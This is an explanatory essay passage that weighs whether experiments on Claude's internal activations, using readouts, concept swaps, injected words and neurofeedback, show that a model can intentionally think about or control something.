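Because of the averaging, the readout picks out words that the activations would make more likely in general, not only the word about to appear. This is why "orange" can rank first when the model is about to write "edly". In the last few layers the readout switches to "edly". The method can only find concepts whose name is a single token. It produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in later layers it still sometimes lists words that the researchers cannot make sense of.

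The words in a readout can also affect what a model does. When Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5. We can't use this test on the fruit, because the sentence about the painting ought to be the same whichever fruit the model represents.

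### "Think about", "ignore" and no instruction

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the fruit and arithmetic tasks with different concepts, sums, wordings and model sizes. They counted a trial as positive if the concept or the answer ranked first in the readout in any layer at any point in the copied sentence.

| What the prompt did | How often the concept or answer came top |
|---|---|
| Gave no instruction about it | Almost never |
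| Told the model to concentrate on it | On most trials, and more often in larger models |
| Mentioned it, with no instruction attached | Only slightly less often than when told to concentrate |
| Forbade the model to think about it | About as often as after a mention |
| Called it irrelevant to the task | Much less often than after a mention, but more than never |

In the first two rows, the model looks obedient. The fourth row resembles what happens with people, who tend to think of a white bear when told not to. The counting task was less reliable and followed a different pattern. With Claude Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 per cent of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on the wording of the request.

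The third row is the main objection to treating any of this as willing. Compared with a prompt that has no instruction, a prompt that tells a model to concentrate on citrus fruits adds both the instruction and the words "citrus fruits". If those words alone put the concept into the readout on most trials, the instruction to concentrate may have very little effect. The model would then resemble the students who said "Tide" after memorising "ocean-moon", and nobody thinks they were carrying out a request.

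The researchers' counting method may exaggerate this similarity. A concept that ranked first once, in one layer, counted as much as one that ranked first throughout the sentence. By that standard, a person who hears the word "lemon" and forgets it a second later would score the same as one who pictures lemons for half a minute. So an instruction to concentrate might make a concept last longer without changing the score much.

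### Seven, which nobody had mentioned

The arithmetic task seems to offer a better reply. A prompt that asks for 3² − 2 does not contain the word "seven", so the word cannot have primed itself. The model had to work it out, and "nine" appeared in earlier layers than "seven", as the calculation requires. In a related experiment, the answer reached the top five words in 95 per cent of trials when the sum was the only extra task, and in 72 per cent when the model also had to concentrate on something else.

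This shows that the readout does more than echo the prompt, but not that the model did the arithmetic *because* of the instruction. A person who sees "2 + 2" on a poster will probably think "four" without meaning to add anything. In the arithmetic task, too, a mention worked almost as well as an instruction to concentrate. If the mention gave only the problem, the model does arithmetic whether or not anyone asks it to. But if the mention gave the answer, "seven" was already in the prompt, and the comparison is not evidence about unrequested arithmetic.

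The prompts that called something irrelevant are stronger evidence. They named the concept, as the bare mentions did, but it ranked first much less often in every model tested. The name alone cannot explain that difference, so the meaning of the rest of the sentence must have mattered.

Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with line lengths, using the same passage in each test. When Claude continued the passage, it broke its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and they appeared at even more points when they asked for the number's first letter, although the answer, "F", contains no number. The model must have had some information about line length all along, but it appeared in the readout only when a question required it.

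A model may have learned from its training texts that whatever a writer calls irrelevant seldom comes up again. That would explain how the model came to respond to the meaning of "irrelevant", which people also learned from other people's use of the word.

### A promised reward and a disowned word

Lindsey had already tried a simpler version with earlier Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025). Lindsey told a model to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the model's activations matched a pattern representing that word. The match was closer when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but even when it was told not to, the match was closer than it would otherwise have been. Every model in the study behaved this way,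 including the least capable.

Some prompts offered a reward instead of giving an instruction, with wording like "If you think about X, you will be rewarded", and the results were similar. To respond to this, a person would have to want the reward and see that thinking about aquariums was a way to get it, which is more than obeying. That comes close to acting for a reason on the modest reading, but the prompt still names aquariums, so priming could explain the result.

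A prompt could mention both aquariums and lighthouses and promise a reward for thinking about only one of them. If the activations changed to match when the promise moved from aquariums to lighthouses, the promise would be having some effect on them. The prompt could then add that the reward had turned out to be worthless, which would be roughly equivalent to spoiling a rat's food. A model that was representing lighthouses for the sake of the reward should then stop representing them.

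Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell which words it meant to produce. Lindsey inserted "bread" into a conversation as if Claude Opus 4.1 had given it as an answer, though it made no sense there. In its next reply, Claude said the word was an accident. When Lindsey reran the conversation with activations representing bread added at a point before the inserted answer, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

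The visible conversation was the same both times, so Claude cannot have judged only by whether "bread" looked out of place. Its answer also depended on its activations from before the word appeared. People seem to do something similar when they notice a slip of the tongue because the word they said was not the one they had in mind.

But Lindsey had planted a representation of bread, not an intention to say it, and Claude took responsibility for a word it had not produced. Its mistake was a little like that of the patients who thought they had moved when a surgeon stimulated their parietal cortex. The experiment is good evidence that a model's reports about its intentions can depend on its earlier activations, but it does not show that those activations ever amount to an intention. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other models, and Lindsey stresses that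 abilities of this kind are highly unreliable.

### Raising a score without knowing what it measures

In all these experiments, the prompt named what the model was supposed to think about. Neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience, avoids this. In one version, a person in a scanner looks at a circle and tries to make it bigger. The circle's size depends on a score computed from her brain activity, but nobody tells her how. By trial and error, people can learn to produce the activity that earns a high score.

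Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this to open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They showed a model up to 256 sentences about good and bad conduct, each with a label of 0 or 1 that depended on the model's activations when it processed that sentence. They then told the model to imitate one of the labels. When it wrote a new sentence, its activations moved in the requested direction. When the researchers supplied the sentence, so that the model could not shift its activations by choosing its words, the effect was much smaller but did not disappear. They concluded that models can control their activations.

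Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that anyone who read the examples could guess what the labels meant. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people, a model can write another sentence about helping people, and its activations will follow from the words. They think the same objection applies when the researchers supply the sentence, because the activations may reflect a sentence about helping people that the model was preparing to write.

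This is a good objection to the claim that models can detect and adjust their own activations. It has less bearing on whether they can will anything, because willing does not require knowledge of one's own activations. A woman who calms herself by picturing a beach changes her brain activity on purpose, though she knows nothing about her neurons and anyone could have suggested the beach. Preparing a kind sentence while the text contains a different one is much like representing an orange while copying a sentence about a painting.

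Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test. They told four models to produce the same fixed sentence 50 times and get the highest score they could, but didn't explain the scoring. One score measured how emotionally positive the activations were. In some sessions positive activations earned high scores, in others negative ones did, and in others the scores were random. In all three kinds of session, activations in the middle layer became more positive over time.

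The researchers then tested whether the sessions had ended differently depending on which activations they rewarded. They made 120 comparisons, using different models, layers, kinds of sentence and measures, some of which relied on the model's own judgement of the sentence. The difference was significant and in the right direction in 45 of them, but it was always small. The results were also inconsistent. For positive or negative feeling, 24 of 40 comparisons were significant, but for whether a statement was true, only 8 of 40 were. For one Qwen model, 19 of 30 were significant, compared with 6 for a larger one.

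Forty-five is far more than chance should produce, since the researchers had corrected for the number of comparisons. But a conversation full of high scores may be more cheerful than one full of low scores. When positive activations received the high scores, the cheerful tone could have made the activations more positive without the model controlling them.

The researchers accept that a model could fail their test and still have the ability. All four models are also less capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ji-An and colleagues point out that people usually practise neurofeedback for hours or days, long enough to make lasting changes to the connections between their neurons, whereas nothing comparable changed in the models. A person who could not enlarge the circle in her first session might still be able to think of a lemon when asked.

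### Likenesses to human thought

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the theory that inspired Gurnee and colleagues' work. It holds that specialised systems do most of the brain's processing automatically, and that we are conscious only of the small part that enters a "global workspace", where all of those systems can use it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache argue that the readout has revealed something similar in Claude. The representations it finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but Claude can report them, and many parts of the network can use them. Routine skills, such as breaking lines in the right place, still work without them.

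One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggests a further likeness, that Claude can imagine something is so without being fooled, as a child can when pretending that a banana is a telephone. They showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, another programming language. "Python" rose sharply in the readout. But a separate measure of the code's language, taken from the rest of the activations, hardly changed, although it changed a lot when the code really was in Python.

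The model also seems limited in how much it can do at once. It could hold two concepts in mind with little loss. But when it was given both a concept and a sum, the two hardly ever appeared in the readout at the same token, and the answer to the sum appeared on fewer trials. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the readout contains around six separate ideas at a time, compared with the three or four that people can usually hold in working memory.

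They also list large differences. A brain's workspace keeps itself active, while a model computes only in response to text. Claude has no body to feel pleasure or pain, and its conversations make no lasting change to its connections. But they note that a model left to continue its own text produces something a little like a wandering mind.

Another difference is that a person who keeps lemons in mind for thirty seconds has to remember what she is supposed to be doing, whereas a model has access to all the earlier text each time it produces a token. The model doesn't have to remember the instruction, just as a cook with the recipe open doesn't have to remember the next step. The cook still acts on purpose, but if "orange" lasts throughout a sentence, this is weaker evidence of sustained effort than thirty seconds of activity in a patient's brain.

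The commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, who ran new experiments in response, and Dehaene used a Claude model to help with the first draft. The commentary's comparison with the brain is valuable but not an independent check on the results. Both neuroscientists also think that being conscious is nothing more than having information available in this way, which many philosophers deny. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

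### Responding to an instruction and acting on it

A person can will an action even when they do it because someone asked, as when a man makes tea only on request. People who say a model is "merely" responding to an instruction presumably mean that the instruction acts on it like a doctor's hammer on a knee. The patient kicks regardless of what he understands or what the kick is for.

Claude's activations depend on what an instruction means, as the prompts about irrelevance and the questions about line length show. There is less evidence that they serve a purpose. The best evidence is an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. When they removed the representation of France from the earlier of the layers they studied, Claude gave the forbidden answer,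 "France", about five times as often. When they asked which country the sentence *was* describing, removing the representation from those layers made hardly any difference. So the model needed the representation to avoid the word, much as Joan had to notice she was about to bid before she could stop herself.

If a model were trying to do something, we might also expect some sign when it failed. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about various things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The forbidden word appeared in the readout on nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93 per cent of trials and "damn" on 82 per cent, but neither ever appeared when Claude was told to think about the bridge. In a version of the model not yet trained as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent.

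We can't tell whether Claude had noticed its own failure, because it failed almost every time and there were too few successes to compare with the failures. The words may come from the instruction, since people often fail when told not to think of something, and a model could have learned this from what people write about it.

The priming objection also applies to patients in a scanner, but when Owen's team tested a healthy volunteer, merely hearing about tennis produced no sustained activity. In Gurnee and colleagues' models, mentioning a thing had almost as much effect as an instruction to think of it. The evidence on this point is therefore stronger for the patients, although it relies on one volunteer and the two checks measured different things.

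A better test for the model would follow the one given to Monti's patient, who answered questions by choosing what to imagine. Researchers could tell Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits if the answer to a question is "yes" and on farm animals if it is "no", ask the question, and have it copy the sentence about the painting. Since the prompt would name both categories, priming could not explain why "orange" appeared after one question and "cow" after another. Like the patient who imagined tennis, the model would be representing fruit in order to answer.

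Even a perfect score would probably persuade fewer people than the patient's five correct answers did. Researchers could compare his brain activity with that of healthy volunteers, but they can't make a similar comparison for Claude's activations because there is no model that everyone already agrees can will things.
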